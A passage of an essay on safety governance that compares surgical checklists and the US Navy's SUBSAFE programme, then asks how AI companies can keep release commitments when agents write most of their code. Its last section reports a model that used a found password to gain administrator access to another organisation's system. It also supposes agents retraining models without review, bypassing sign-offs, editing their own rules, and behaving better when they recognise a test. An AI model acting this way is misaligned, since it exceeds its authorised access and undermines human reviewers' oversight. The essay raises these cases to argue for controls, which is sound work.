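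Neither Haynes nor Urbach had a comparison group of hospitals without checklists, so part of the difference between their results may be due to other changes at the eight hospitals. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports almost 30% lower odds of death at a hospital in Chile and suggests that the standard of care beforehand matters.

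The way hospitals introduced the checklist may matter as well. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box without the surgeon taking part. South Carolina offered its hospitals a voluntary twelve-part programme. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes how each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives to run it. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, while at the other 44 it went from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that volunteer for and complete such a programme are probably better run than most, so the programme probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

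A checklist could save lives directly, by making sure that somebody gives the antibiotics, or indirectly, by getting the team to talk. Release software can ensure that required steps happen better than a checklist can, because it doesn't rely on anyone to tick a box honestly, but it doesn't get the team to talk. An engineer who is uneasy about something the software doesn't check needs an occasion to mention it, such as a five-minute call before each release in which the reviewer asks everyone what has changed.

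### SUBSAFE

The US Navy has combined most of these designs for more than 60 years. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and let in seawater. Shipyard workers had used a new method to test 145 of about 3,000 similar joints, and found 14% of the tested joints substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep submarines watertight and able to surface after flooding.

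In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that three independent offices share responsibility for a submarine's safety. A technical authority sets the standards, a programme manager builds or repairs the submarine on time and within budget, and a safety office audits the work. Before the submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved, and the official must confirm that they all agree.

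SUBSAFE's rule is stricter than telling everybody that they may stop work. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority in April 2010, when the crew got pressure readings they couldn't explain. They discussed them, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on, and 11 people died in the blowout. They may simply have believed the explanation. Still, when nobody says anything, a launch goes ahead under a rule that lets anyone object, but not under SUBSAFE's rule.

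The Navy also has a rule that roughly covers the late retraining. Once a submarine has its certificate, anyone who works on a critical part must record what they did and sign for it, and the Navy must restore that part to its certified condition. Without such records there is no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Workers must also know whether SUBSAFE affects their own jobs, which is close to what awareness means here. NAVSEA, the naval command that runs SUBSAFE, keeps the records for the life of each submarine, so they remain after the people who signed them have left.

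Each year staff must attend training based on the loss of the Thresher. They watch a video about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Online courses have done poorly in trials, but this one is hard to complete without paying attention, and the audits and signatures remind people of its content for the rest of the year. The training has to be repeated because staff leave and new people join. From 1998, the command hired more than 1,000 engineers for a net gain of 300, so about 700 must have left.

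Even this programme decayed. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy ordered an evaluation in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in 1985, before any submarine was lost as a result. An AI company that has never had a catastrophe would be at least as likely to relax, and it would need somebody outside the product teams whose job is to notice when standards slip.

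Fifty-three years after the Thresher sank, NAVSEA was still using the anniversary to warn staff against "ignorance, arrogance and complacency". Sullivan's main evidence that SUBSAFE works is that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and has never lost one with a SUBSAFE certificate. The comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were far more dangerous in 1915. Between the Second World War and the Thresher, the Navy lost only two outside combat, one after battery explosions and the other in a collision, and SUBSAFE might not have saved either. That leaves the Thresher as the only comparable loss in about 18 years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose two or three more by 2003, with about a one-in-ten chance of losing none by luck. The record is good evidence that the programme works, but weaker than Sullivan's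 comparison suggests. It also can't show which part of SUBSAFE matters most.

Other organisations may find the design hard to adopt, even if they admire it. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report*, published on 20 December 2002, noted that the Navy verified compliance independently of the programme's managers, and suggested that NASA consider doing the same. Forty Navy staff were visiting the Kennedy Space Center for the next stage of the exchange in the week that Columbia launched from there on its final flight.

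An AI company would find the Navy's slow pace especially hard to copy, because a submarine takes years to build and keeps the same hull for decades, while a model may change several times in a week. SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery, and other programmes cover fires, weapons and reactors. A company could apply that much rigour to two or three commitments about catastrophic risks, but probably not to every promise it has published.

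### When AI agents do the engineering

All these designs assume that the people who know the rules also do the work. At some AI companies that is no longer true. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to its share prospectus (reported in Montoro (2026), *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The share was over 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Google has automated some of this work too, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that "humans remain involved".

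In the launch-day example, the engineer might now ask an agent on Tuesday night to stop the model refusing harmless questions, then go to bed. The agent decides a little retraining would work best, does it, and puts the new version in the release queue. The engineer knows that a retrained model needs a new review, but she doesn't know that this one was retrained.

Staff may also learn less from each other when they use agents. One Anthropic employee described work before Claude as a series of small favours between colleagues that each created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". A new engineer who asks a colleague for help with a script may hear about the review rule in passing, but an agent can mention the rule only if somebody has told it about the rule.

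The simplest remedy is to put the commitment in the agent's written instructions. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent that worked unattended for 11 hours at Google, guided by prompts and files of rules. A similar file could tell an agent the same three things an engineer needs to know: that any retraining voids the review, that the model must then be taken out of the queue, and which reviewer to notify if unsure.

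In some ways agents are easier to keep informed than staff. A company can give every agent the current rules at the start of every task, so turnover and forgotten training aren't problems. It can also run the launch-day case a thousand times with different wording and count how often the agent calls the reviewers, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. But if the rules file is out of date, every agent will follow the wrong rule at once. Anthropic's policy went through several versions in the first half of 2026, so someone has to be responsible for updating the file whenever the policy changes.

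Agents don't always stay within their instructions, so the company also has to limit what they can do. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) quotes a case from Anthropic's filing in which an early version of a model couldn't abort an impossible task and "used a password it found to gain administrator access" to another organisation's system. An agent trying to finish a launch could try to bypass a missing signature in the same way. It should therefore not be able to sign a review, change the release check or edit its own rules, or have access to passwords that would let it do so.

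The remaining check is human review, but reviewers have much less time for each change than they used to. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Montoro points out that the company doesn't define a contribution. If an engineer used to spend two hours reading a colleague's code for the day, she would now have to read that amount in less than three minutes to get through 45 times as much in the same two hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

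Automated review helps, but it doesn't catch everything. Anthropic estimates that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that led to past incidents on its chatbot's website. A change can also break a commitment without containing a bug. For example, a retrained model might work well and still break one.

Human reviewers can do a good job if the company gives them little enough to review. After the overnight run at Google, they considered six optimisations and shipped two. An AI company could reserve its reviewers' time for changes that affect a commitment, such as any change to a model that has already passed its tests, to the tests, or to the monitoring and release software. The software can flag most of these changes without input from the agent. A named person should sign for each one, as the Navy's workers do, and the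 obvious choice is the engineer who gave the agent the task. She can't honestly sign for eleven hours of work that she hasn't looked at, so the company would have to make agents stop and report to her before they change a model that the reviewers have signed.
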